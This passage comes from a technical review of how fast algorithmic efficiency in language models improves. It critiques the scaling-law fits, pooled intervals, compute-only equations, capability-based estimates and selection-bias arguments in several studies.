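Ho and colleagues attribute the changes to correcting errors they found when they rechecked the data and to pooling the specifications differently. They do not list the corrections or show how much each change contributed. Only the corrections can explain the new result for the preferred specification, since pooling doesn't affect it.

Converting the published coefficients directly gives a doubling time of 8.7 months for the preprint and 6.6 months for the NeurIPS version. The difference comes mainly from the data exponent β, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030. Changing only β in the preprint's fit also gives 6.6 months. The other coefficients changed too, but their effects cancel.

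The change of 0.010 in β is about one standard error, and Ho and colleagues say the new results are well within their earlier uncertainty. A change of that size would be unsurprising with a new sample of models, which is the kind of variation a standard error describes. But the sample was mostly the same, and both versions report 103 transformers and 127 other models. Corrections to this dataset moved the estimate by a quarter, which suggests that the estimate depends heavily on a small number of entries.

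#### The eight-month headline

Both abstracts say that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, but they take that figure from different estimates. The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, which matches the preferred specification's estimate of 8.4 months. The NeurIPS abstract gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, which matches the pooled estimate of 7.5 months. If the NeurIPS abstract had still used the preferred specification, its headline figure would have fallen to six months.

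The NeurIPS version also labels the pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months inconsistently, as 90% in the abstract and an appendix but as 95% in the main results. The 90% label is correct, because the footnote gives the 95% interval as 0.9 to 24.6 months.

Some other numbers did not change when they should have. The conclusion still gives a range of 3-fold to 46-fold for the transformer's compute-equivalent gain (the increase in compute that would have improved results as much as the transformer did). That is the preprint's 95% interval, and the new 90% interval is 4.3-fold to 34.5-fold. The 22,000-fold extrapolation is also the same in both versions, although the preprint's pooled estimate of 7.8 months would have given about 15,000-fold.

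In May 2026, Epoch AI's summary still gave the older, narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months around the estimate of eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the eight months without an interval, next to two estimates from other sources that correspond to about 6 and 7.5 months. This agreement is weak evidence for the eight-month estimate, because the wider interval runs from 2 to 22 months and nearly any plausible estimate would fall within it.

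### The pooled estimate

The pooled estimate is meant to include uncertainty about which equation is right. Ho and colleagues run the bootstrap for each equation, put all the doubling times into one list, and take its median and percentiles.

In the preprint, the list came from the ten combinations of specification and regularisation strength with the lowest cross-validation errors. Judging by the published errors, these ten covered only five specifications (7, 8, 10, 12 and 15), some of them two or three times at different strengths. Specification 9, which has separate constants and attributes all progress to parameters, narrowly missed inclusion, with an error of 0.04925 compared with 0.0492 for the last combination included. The NeurIPS version uses each specification once, at its best strength. Its plot of the pooled specifications shows 13 of the 15 candidates, including both that attribute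 all progress to parameters.

This represents disagreement between equations better. It probably also explains why the slow end of the 95% interval moved from 17.6 to 24.6 months, since attributing progress to parameters tends to give long doubling times.

Yearly factors show how wide the new interval is:

| | Doubling time, months | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Fast end, 95% | 0.9 | about 10,000-fold |
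| Fast end, 90% | 1.7 | about 130-fold |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.0-fold |
| Slow end, 90% | 22.5 | 1.4-fold |
| Slow end, 95% | 24.6 | 1.4-fold |

The slow end of the 90% interval seems further from the median than the fast end in months, but the fast end is much further away when the figures are converted to yearly factors. The fast end, a 130-fold gain each year, isn't believable. It would let a developer match a two-year-old model with about one 17,000th of its compute, whereas the direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi imply savings of roughly 4-fold and 3-fold over two years. Ho and colleagues say they are also sceptical of the fast end and report it for transparency. The slow end, a gain of about 40% a year, is much harder to rule out.

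#### What equal weights mean

If we picked one of the specifications at random, with equal chances, and then one of its refits at random, the estimated doubling time would fall within the pooled interval 90% of the time. The interval is a useful summary of how much the estimates vary, but it does not mean that the true doubling time has a 90% probability of lying in that range.

Equal weighting takes no account of how well each specification predicts, which is reasonable here because the differences in cross-validation error are mostly too small to mean much. The bigger problem is that the result depends on which specifications the researchers happened to include. Adding several more that attribute all progress to parameters would lengthen the pooled doubling time without any new evidence, and adding near-copies of the preferred specification would shorten it.

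A single unusual specification can also determine one end of the interval. If 13 specifications contribute equally, each supplies 7.7% of the list, while each tail outside a 90% interval contains only 5%, so all the results beyond 22.5 months could come from one specification. Reporting the median and interval for each specification would show whether the width comes from disagreement between specifications or from noise within each one. The published plot shows this roughly, but without numbers.

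Pooling also cannot account for errors common to every specification. All of the specifications use the same dataset and benchmarks, and define training data as dataset size. None includes a measure of how good each developer's methods were, so the selection bias that Whitfill describes could affect all of them. More refits or variants of the same equation would not widen the interval to allow for this bias. Correcting it would take different data, such as experiments that vary compute while keeping the algorithm fixed.

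## Equations with compute as the only input

An equation with compute as its only input is a natural way to estimate a doubling time for effective compute. Ho and colleagues tried this and rejected it because it gave implausibly fast estimates of progress. Later studies use the same form, but they measure scores on tests of ability instead of loss, and most estimate the effect of compute separately from the trend over time.

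The rejected specification is

L = γ_k + exp[a_k − α_year·t − α_C·ln(C/C_0)]

Here k is the benchmark, γ_k is its irreducible loss, and C is training compute, calculated as 6·N·D. As in the fit on image classifiers, the doubling time is

T_C = ln 2·α_C/α_year

Ho and colleagues report doubling times of one to five months. The scaling exponent α_C was only 0.004, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.012.

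### The two objections

Their first objection is that the equation ignores the balance between parameters and data. It predicts the same loss for a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as for one with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, because the product of parameters and tokens is the same. With the published Chinchilla constants, the predicted loss is over 400 for the first model and 1.90 for the second. Nobody trains models like the first one, but the ratio of tokens to parameters varies by more than five orders of magnitude across models in the dataset.

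This objection is correct, but moderate imbalances raise the loss only slightly. The Chinchilla law predicts losses for Gopher and Chinchilla that differ by only 0.05 nats, despite an almost 20-fold difference in tokens per parameter. That gap is much smaller than the typical prediction error of any of the specifications, so the problem comes mainly from extreme imbalances.

The second objection is that the equation scales wrongly. To show this, Ho and colleagues set α = β and A = B in the Chinchilla law, which makes the reducible loss proportional to

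(N^α + D^α)/(N·D)^α

In the compute-only equation, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/(N·D)^α, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If N and D have separate terms with equal coefficients and the same exponent, the loss is instead proportional to 1/N^α + 1/D^α, which equals (N^α + D^α)/(N·D)^α. This numerator grows with scale, so the compute-only loss falls faster for the same α. The paper argues that the fitted exponent in the compute-only equation is very small to compensate.

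This argument explains only part of the result. If N and D grow together, the first expression falls as C^(−α/2), so halving the exponent makes the two equations agree. More generally, the exponent for optimally split compute is αβ/(α+β), which is 0.022 in the preferred specification. The reported exponent of 0.004 is less than a fifth of that, and the top of its interval is also well below 0.022.

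The difference between the exponents greatly changes the doubling time. In the preferred specification, a year of progress lowers the loss of the smallest WikiText-103 model by about 1.7%. If α_year is 0.017, an exponent of 0.022 gives a doubling time of about 11 months, while an exponent of 0.004 gives about two months.

Errors in measuring compute may also have lowered the estimated exponent. Because D is dataset size, 6·N·D understates the compute of early models that made many passes over their data. Compute then seems to have grown faster than it did, and each doubling seems to help less.

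### A fit that probably failed

Ho and colleagues also say that the compute-only equation predicts far worse than any other they considered. This is true in the preprint, but the error is large enough to suggest that something went wrong with the fit.

Their preprint gives a cross-validation error of 0.72 for the compute-only specification. The preferred specification has an error of 0.049 and explains about 91% of the variance in loss, so the total variance must be about 0.049/0.09 = 0.54. Predicting the average loss for every model would therefore give an error of about 0.54, which is lower than the compute-only equation's error.

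Even if the compute-only equation is wrong, its error should not be this large. Setting α_year and α_C to zero reduces the equation to a constant for each benchmark, which would predict at least about as well as the overall average. A successful fit should do at least as well as that. Regularisation does not explain the error, which was 0.720 with no penalty and rose only to 0.736 with the strongest. The optimiser may have stopped at a poor solution, or the data or code may have contained a mistake.

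The NeurIPS version supports this explanation. The error there is 0.055, which corresponds to explaining about 89% of the variance:

| Specification | Error, preprint | Error, NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Compute only | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |
| No time term, separate exponents for transformers | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| No time term | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

The compute-only equation now has an 18% higher error than the preferred specification, but it predicts better than both equations without a time term. Ho and colleagues still describe it in the text as far worse than all the others, evidently because they did not update that sentence.

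They also left the exponent of 0.004, its interval and the doubling times of one to five months unchanged, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with the new error. The equation they list for cross-validation omits γ_k. With this equation, an exponent of 0.004 means that increasing compute by eight orders of magnitude lowers the loss by only 7%, or about 0.3 nats for a model with a loss of 4.7. Losses in the dataset have a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats, so an equation with such a weak effect of compute is very unlikely to explain 89% of the variance. The published exponent and doubling times may therefore come from the failed fit. Refitting the equation to the public, corrected data would show whether they do.

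The case against this specification is therefore weaker than it looks. Ignoring the balance between parameters and data is a real defect, but most of the evidence that the equation predicts badly no longer holds, and the implausible doubling times may result from a fitting error.

### From loss to capability scores

A compute-only equation also suits outcomes other than loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used one to estimate algorithmic progress from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they first put all the models on a common scale:

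score = σ(a·(S − d))

Here S is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65.

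They then related capability to training compute:

S = η·ln C + b

The slope η is the gain in capability per unit of ln C with the same algorithms, and b measures algorithmic quality. If b rises by Δb in a year, the ln C needed for the same capability falls by Δb/η, so efficiency improves by a factor of exp(Δb/η) that year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the slope within three families of Meta's open models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences in algorithms should not affect the slope. The slopes averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold a year.

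The range is 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because the slope is so uncertain. There were only four models in each family, and the families disagree:

| Family used for the slope | Slope η | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A low slope means extra compute explains less of the rise in capability, so the calculation attributes more of the rise to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

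The central estimate also depends on which models represent progress. Using the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave a gain of about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3- to 40-fold. The most capable model is not always the most efficient, since a developer can make up for weaker algorithms by spending more.

#### What happens without the model families

Two other fits in the same paper show how much the separate slope matters. One estimates η from all the models with known compute, without a time term. The slope rises to 0.22 and the gain falls to 2.7-fold a year for the most capable models. The paper notes that this slope is biased upwards because it includes some of the improvement from better algorithms.

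In the other, they estimated the slope and the time trend together:

S = η·ln C + b·t

This is the closest of their fits to the specification that Ho and colleagues had rejected. It gave a gain of about 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. The published coefficient for time is 0.37, which implies a slope of about 0.12. Adding a time trend to the regression thus seems to cut the slope almost in half and change the estimated rate of progress from slow to very fast. As with the loss data, the slope and the time trend are hard to separate in the regression.

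Using model families avoids that problem but introduces two others. One is that models in a family can differ in how close they are to the optimal split between parameters and data. The three LLaMA 3.1 sizes were trained on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens, so the smallest model was much further from the optimal split than the largest. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raises actual compute 51-fold, but by the published Chinchilla constants, the minimum compute needed to reach each model's loss rises about 88-fold. Correcting for this would lower the slope by about an eighth and raise the estimated rate of progress.

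The other problem is compute used outside the final training run. A distilled model's training compute, for example, excludes the compute used to train the model it learned from. Developers often do not disclose distillation, and Ho, Denain and colleagues suggest that even OpenAI's o3 could be partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models, which also added a fourth family for estimating the slope, changed the estimate only slightly, to 5-fold a year.

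#### Direct comparisons

Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of similar capability directly, as a check that needs no slope. They took a capability band 0.3 units wide, found the first model in it with known compute, then looked for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. They fitted a line through these models and repeated the process for other bands. The ten results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The bands overlap, so the results are not independent.

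Small differences in release date can change this method's estimates enormously. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5^12, or over 200 million-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider the method quite unreliable and trust their estimate from model families slightly more.

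*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025 but uses a different index of capability. It gives a median gain of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. For the following year, the researcher expected a 20-fold gain, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

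### Subtracting compute growth from the growth in time horizons

Another measure of capability is the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used it to estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the growth in capability that physical compute cannot explain.

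They assume that the time horizon H depends only on effective compute, A·C, where A is a multiplier for better algorithms:

H = F(A·C)

Let ε be the percentage increase in H from one per cent more compute with the same algorithms. An increase in A has the same effect as an equal increase in C, so

d ln H/dt = ε·(d ln C/dt + d ln A/dt)

Rearranging gives the rate of algorithmic progress:

d ln A/dt = (1/ε)·d ln H/dt − d ln C/dt

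The first term on the right is the total growth in effective compute needed to explain the longer time horizons. Subtracting the growth in physical compute leaves the contribution of algorithms.

The estimate of ε, about 0.45, comes from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by ε, effective compute must have grown at about 1.19/0.454 = 2.62 a year. The published rate for algorithms is 1.265, a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, which leaves about 1.35 for physical compute. The 95% interval for the algorithms rate is 0.667 to 3.614, or gains of 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

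Whitfill and colleagues partly addressed the objection about balance. Before estimating ε, they used the Chinchilla law to replace each model's compute with the minimum compute that would have reached the same loss. A single slope then explained 95% of the variation within the families, compared with 91% using unadjusted compute. This correction requires parameter and token counts, so it works for open model families but not for most leading commercial models.

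They describe 3.5-fold as a close match to Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3-fold. The match is weak evidence because the interval is so wide. Their slope also comes from only two families, and they inferred most of the time horizons in those families from other benchmarks.

#### Why the two capability estimates differ

The residual method is really the same calculation as the one for capability scores. Since b = S − η·ln C, the growth rate of efficiency in that model is

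(1/η)·dS/dt − d ln C/dt

This lets us see why Llama 3.1 gives an estimate of 20-fold a year in one study, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 give 3.5-fold in the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that one unit of capability corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by about 40, or adding 3.69 to its natural logarithm. An ε of 0.454 therefore converts to an η of 0.123, almost exactly their value for Llama 3.1, so the two studies agree on the effect of compute.

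The estimates differ in how quickly capability rose. The capability scores of leading models grew by about 0.55 units a year, which converts to a time-horizon doubling time of about four months instead of seven. Putting four months into the residual formula, with the same ε and growth in compute, gives a gain of about 25-fold a year. METR's data showed a possible change from seven months to four in 2024, so part of the difference may be real acceleration. The rest could come from the choice of benchmarks or the conversion, which fits the data well but not perfectly.

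### Estimating effective parameters first

The augmented scaling law estimates the effects of scale and time together. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) estimated them separately in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They first worked out how many parameters a standard recipe would need to match each model, then looked at how this changed over time.

For the first stage, they trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of data. They fitted a Chinchilla-type equation to the reference models' loss on the answers to benchmark questions. They then used larger open models to relate that loss to benchmark scores. Running both relations backwards turns any score into an effective parameter count, N_eff, which is the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would get the same score. The model's capability density is

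ρ = N_eff/N

The second stage fits a line through the highest densities reached at each date:

ln ρ_max = A·t + B

Across 29 open models released since 2023 and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, A was about 0.007 a day. Density therefore doubled about every 3.3 months, or grew about 12-fold a year.

The separation keeps the effect of time out of the scaling exponents, because they come from experiments with a fixed recipe. But the reference models are tiny compared with many of the models they represent, so the calculation extrapolates far beyond 800 million parameters. Xiao and colleagues also note that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

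More seriously, density does not hold training data fixed. The reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens, while the model under test may have had many more. Suppose a developer uses the reference recipe to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. With the published Chinchilla constants, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need about 82 billion parameters to reach the same loss. The smaller model therefore has a density of about 10 without any improvement in algorithms. Developers trained small models on more and more text in this period, so some of the growth in density probably reflects extra training compute. Density is a good guide to how much compute a model needs to run, but it overstates how much training compute better algorithms save.

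Its growth also depends on what the benchmarks test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applies a simple regression to 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β_0 + β_1·log10 N + β_2·months

The outcome is accuracy on questions that test recall of facts. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Improved training seems to have made small models much better at reasoning without letting them store many more facts. An average over several benchmarks therefore depends on how many of them test reasoning and how many test recall.

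### Why compute became the input

Leading companies often keep their models' parameter and token counts secret, which might explain the return to compute-only equations. Outsiders can sometimes estimate training compute from hardware and training time without knowing either count. Both studies of capability use Epoch AI's compute estimates, which cover some closed models.

Secrecy is probably part of why these equations use only compute, but neither study gives it as the reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted a longer record of progress than any single benchmark provides. Whitfill and colleagues wanted to forecast what would happen if compute growth slowed, so they needed compute as the input. There is also no established equation for capability scores with separate penalties for parameters and data, as there is for loss.

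Studies that need parameter counts have to work around the secrecy about closed models' sizes. Xiao and colleagues used only open models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses open-weight models with published sizes to estimate the sizes of closed ones. An augmented scaling law with separate N and D would also be restricted to open models today, which would exclude many of the most capable ones.

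Some important models lack good compute estimates, so using compute does not entirely remove the problem. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* excludes OpenAI's o1 because it lacks a good estimate, which makes Grok 3 the first model in its capability band. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, which the author thinks is plausible, including it would make the measured decline in that band less steep.

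### The rates side by side

The table gives each estimate as a yearly factor and as the number of months in which the required input halves. The first row, which has parameters and data as separate inputs, is for comparison. The ranges in brackets are not all confidence intervals. The range for the direct comparisons runs from the lowest result to the highest.

| Estimate | Models from | What it holds fixed | Yearly factor | Months to halve |
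|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pooled | 2012–2023 | Loss | 3.0 (1.4 to 130) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Ho and colleagues, compute only | 2012–2023 | Loss | 5 to 4,000 | 1 to 5 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, slope from families, most capable models | to 2025 | Capability score | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.6 (2.1 to no progress) |
| Same, most efficient models | to 2025 | Capability score | 9 (3 to 40) | 3.8 (2.3 to 7.6) |
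| Same paper, slope from all models, most capable models | to 2025 | Capability score | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) | 8.4 (4.4 to 87) |
| Same paper, slope and time together | to 2025 | Capability score | 20 (7 to 40) | 2.8 (2.3 to 4.3) |
| Same paper, direct comparisons | to 2025 | Capability band | 10 (2 to 400) | 3.6 (1.4 to 12) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon | 3.5 (1.9 to 37) | 6.6 (2.3 to 12.5) |
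| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Minimum capability score | 16 to 60 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Benchmark score; counts parameters, not compute | 12 | 3.3 |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 2023–2026 | Factual recall; counts parameters, not compute | no significant gain | no significant gain |

Most of the capability estimates imply faster progress than the pooled estimate from loss, but they also count more kinds of improvement. A capability score rises when developers improve fine-tuning or teach a model to reason before answering, and the loss data don't measure either change. Reasoning also uses more compute each time the model runs. A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that training compute has therefore become a worse measure of the total compute a given capability requires.

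The fastest rates mostly describe catching up with a capability that some model has already reached. Later developers can imitate known methods or train on the earlier model's output, so their savings may be much larger than the gain available to a developer trying to reach a new level of capability.

In Epoch AI's February 2026 overview, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho judged that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly 10-fold or more. He also warned that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. For example, lowering the slope from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimated annual gain from under 4-fold to about 27-fold, if capability rises by 0.6 units a year and compute grows 5.5-fold, roughly the rates implied by the three LLaMA fits.

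## Small exponents and unobserved differences between laboratories

Estimates of progress from loss depend as heavily on the measured effect of scale as estimates from capability scores do. In the augmented scaling law, effective data grow at the rate β_year/β, so a data exponent that is too small makes progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues estimated β at 0.040 in their preprint and 0.030 in the NeurIPS version, while controlled training experiments give about 0.37. In an August 2025 note, Whitfill suggested that selection bias could explain the gap, and that the estimated rate might therefore be about nine times too high. His general warning is sound, but his own equations do not support the factor of nine.

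### The exponent in controlled experiments

The figure of 0.37 comes from *Chinchilla Scaling*, in which Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI re-analysed the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues. They did not have the original data, so they used a published plot to reconstruct it for 245 of the more than 400 models. Each dot's position gave a language model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss, to an accuracy of about 0.01. They left out five models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, which had unusually high losses, and fitted the Chinchilla law to the other 240. They calculated standard errors from 4,000 bootstrap refits.

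| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Replication (standard error) | Replication with the five outliers (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |

The replication's standard error implies a 95% interval for β of about 0.33 to 0.41. The preprint by Ho and colleagues gives a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062, so sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

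Hoffmann and colleagues got a lower β because their fitting program stopped too early. It averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made further improvements small enough to trigger the stopping rule. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The same fault made their confidence intervals far too narrow. They gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α+β), which determines how the best model size grows with compute, but an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published equation introduced another error, raising the data penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

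The corrected fit implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, whereas their published coefficients imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the recommendation holds up when the analysis is perturbed. These results are better evidence for the ratio of the two exponents than for their size, because doubling both would leave β/(α+β) unchanged.

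Whitfill cites both papers for a β of about 0.37, but only the replication gives that value. The original paper's estimate from experiments is 0.285, which is still seven times the exponent in the preprint.

### How laboratories' choices bias the fit

The augmented scaling law assumes that all models published at the same time use equally good algorithms. Whitfill points out that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than university researchers, in the same year. If laboratories do differ, they probably learn how good their algorithms are from small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use. Those inputs then depend on differences in algorithm quality that are missing from the regression.

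Economists face a similar problem when they measure productivity as a residual, the growth in output that inputs do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this comparison because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual too.

To calculate the bias, Whitfill simplified the law to one input by assuming unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss. Let ε be a laboratory's unobserved advantage in using data, compared with the trend for its date. A positive ε means that each token is worth more than usual. The true relation is

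ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·t − β·ε

The regression leaves out ε. By definition, ε has no trend over time, but it may be related to how large a dataset is for its date. Suppose that ln D rises by h a year on average, and that a dataset one unit of ln D above this trend goes with an advantage that is r higher on average. The best prediction of ε from the observed variables is then r·(ln D − h·t), plus a constant. Putting this into the equation gives the coefficients that the regression will find in a large sample:

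β_fit = β·(1 + r)

β_year,fit = β_year − β·r·h

If g = β_year/β is the true rate of progress, the estimated rate is

g_fit = (g − r·h)/(1 + r)

and the bias is

g_fit − g = −r·(g + h)/(1 + r)

By Whitfill's theorem, the bias has the opposite sign to r if datasets grow over time, more data helps, algorithms improve, and r is greater than −1.

If r is positive, the laboratories with unusually large datasets also have better algorithms. The regression attributes the benefit of both to data, so the exponent is too large. Since datasets grow every year, the regression then attributes too much of the improvement over time to data and too little to algorithms. Dividing a year coefficient that is too small by an exponent that is too large makes progress look too slow. If r is negative, both errors go the other way and progress looks too fast.

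The two errors cancel when β_fit is multiplied by g_fit + h, giving β·(g + h), the true yearly fall in log loss. However strong the selection, the regression estimates this total correctly and misestimates only how much of it came from larger datasets.

### The simulation

Whitfill tested the formula on simulated losses. He used the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, and set the true exponent to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 45% a year, about half the rate they had found. These rates are logarithmic, so 45% means growth by a factor of 1.57 a year. He gave each model a random value of ε, varied the correlation between ε and ln D, and fitted the regression 1,000 times at each correlation.

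A true rate of 45% came out as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and as 93% when it was −0.5. The formula reproduces both results if h is about 0.95 and r is about 0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. This also gives the exponents that the regression must have found:

| Correlation between ln D and ε | Fitted exponent | Estimated progress per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
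| 0.5 | 0.46 | 16.5% | 50 |
| None | 0.37 | 45% | 18 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 93% | 9 |

A modest error in the exponent comes with a large error in the estimated rate of progress, because the year coefficient changes too. With a correlation of −0.5, the exponent is only a quarter too low, but the estimated rate is twice the true rate.

Whitfill warned against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much laboratories differ. He set the standard deviation of ε to half the average progress since the reference date. If the average model came out seven years after that date, a laboratory one standard deviation above the trend would get almost five times as much from each token as an average one. That gap is large but perhaps not unreasonable for a dataset that includes both student projects and the largest companies.

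### Which sign is likely

Whitfill gives an argument for each sign of the correlation. It could be positive because companies that are good at building very large datasets also tend to be good at designing algorithms.

It could be negative because better algorithms reduce the need for data. He imagines that Anthropic has such good algorithms that it can beat xAI's best model with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more.

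The second argument seems weak for leading companies, which have kept scaling up even when ahead. But the way models entered the dataset gives other reasons to expect a negative correlation. A small model is more likely to appear in a paper if it does unusually well for its size, and when a paper reported many models, Ho and colleagues gave priority to those with the lowest perplexity. The small models in the sample may therefore have better algorithms than typical small models.

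The relevance of the training text has a similar effect. Web text resembles the benchmarks' test text less than the benchmarks' own training text does, so each token in a much larger web dataset may help less. The part of this difference that does not vary with the date is included in ε and makes large datasets look less valuable.

Random errors in recording D also act like a negative correlation. Like the errors in compute for image classifiers, they lower the exponent and raise the estimated rate of progress, even if all laboratories have identical algorithms.

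None of this establishes whether the correlation is positive or negative. The largest transformers in the sample came from some of the best-funded laboratories, as the argument for a positive correlation would imply.

### Testing the factor of nine

Whitfill's factor of nine comes from dividing the exponent found in experiments, 0.37, by the preprint's 0.04. He called it a first-pass estimate and noted that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection bias.

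Replacing both exponents in the preprint with those from the replication, and keeping the year coefficients, gives a doubling time of about six years instead of 8.7 months. The direct comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi suggest much faster progress, with halving times of about 12 and 17 months. Ho and colleagues also cite Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model on an English-to-French translation benchmark with 61 times less compute. With a doubling time of six years, the saving over those three years would be only about 1.4-fold. Selection could affect these comparisons too, but they do not depend on a fitted exponent.

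The calculation is wrong because it corrects the exponent but not the year coefficient. In Whitfill's own derivation, selection that biases one also biases the other, since together they must account for the total fall in loss.

In the preprint, β is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036. With h at 0.95, the fitted data penalty falls by 0.036 + 0.040 × 0.95 = 0.074 a year on a log scale, or about 7%. If the true exponent were 0.37, growth in datasets alone would have lowered the penalty by 0.37 × 0.95 = 0.35 a year, nearly five times as much. The corrected year coefficient would then be 0.074 − 0.35 = −0.28, which would mean, absurdly, that each token was worth less than half as much as the year before. The year coefficient is negative for any exponent above 0.074/0.95, or about 0.08.

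So selection could explain an exponent that is half its true value, but not one that is a ninth of it. The test is rough because it treats the data term as Whitfill's one-input equation, while the real fit has a second input and separate constants for each benchmark. It also uses a growth rate inferred from his simulation. Still, the margin is wide enough that selection is very unlikely to be the main reason for the gap between 0.04 and 0.37.

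Milder selection could still matter a great deal. If r is −0.25, as in the simulation, the corrected exponent is only slightly higher, at 0.053 rather than 0.040, but the rate of progress in data falls from 90% to 44% a year and the doubling time becomes twice as long.

### The effect of leaving out irreducible loss

A better explanation for much of the gap is that β in the Chinchilla law describes how fast the reducible part of the loss falls, while the exponents in Ho and colleagues' model describe how fast the total loss falls, because they set the irreducible loss E to zero. Most of the total loss may be irreducible.

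With one input, the law including E is

L = E + B·exp(−β·ln D − β_year·t)

Differentiating ln L gives the slopes that a regression without E would find near a given loss:

slope in ln D = −β·(L − E)/L

slope in t = −β_year·(L − E)/L

Both slopes shrink by the same factor, the share of the loss that is reducible. For a loss of 3 and an E of 1.8, this share is 1.2/3 = 0.4, and an exponent of 0.37 looks like one of about 0.15. The closer a model is to the irreducible loss, the stronger the effect:

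| Loss | Reducible share, if E = 1.8 | Apparent exponent, if β = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 64% | 0.24 |
| 4.0 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 3.0 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 28% | 0.10 |
| 2.0 | 10% | 0.04 |

Only models as good as Gopher or Chinchilla, whose losses on WikiText-103 were about 2.0, would show an exponent as low as 0.04 for this reason alone. At a loss of 3, the remaining gap is a factor of four with the preprint's exponent and five with the NeurIPS one. These figures are only a guide, because the E of 1.8 applies to the text and vocabulary that Hoffmann and colleagues used and may differ for WikiText-103.

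The reducible share cancels in β_year/β, at least for models with similar losses, so leaving out E does not bias the rate of progress the way selection does. But the calculation that gave a factor of nine is inconsistent, because it divides a year coefficient for total loss by an exponent for reducible loss. Adjusting the exponent to 0.15, for a loss of 3, lowers the factor to about four. This still assumes that the year coefficient is unbiased.

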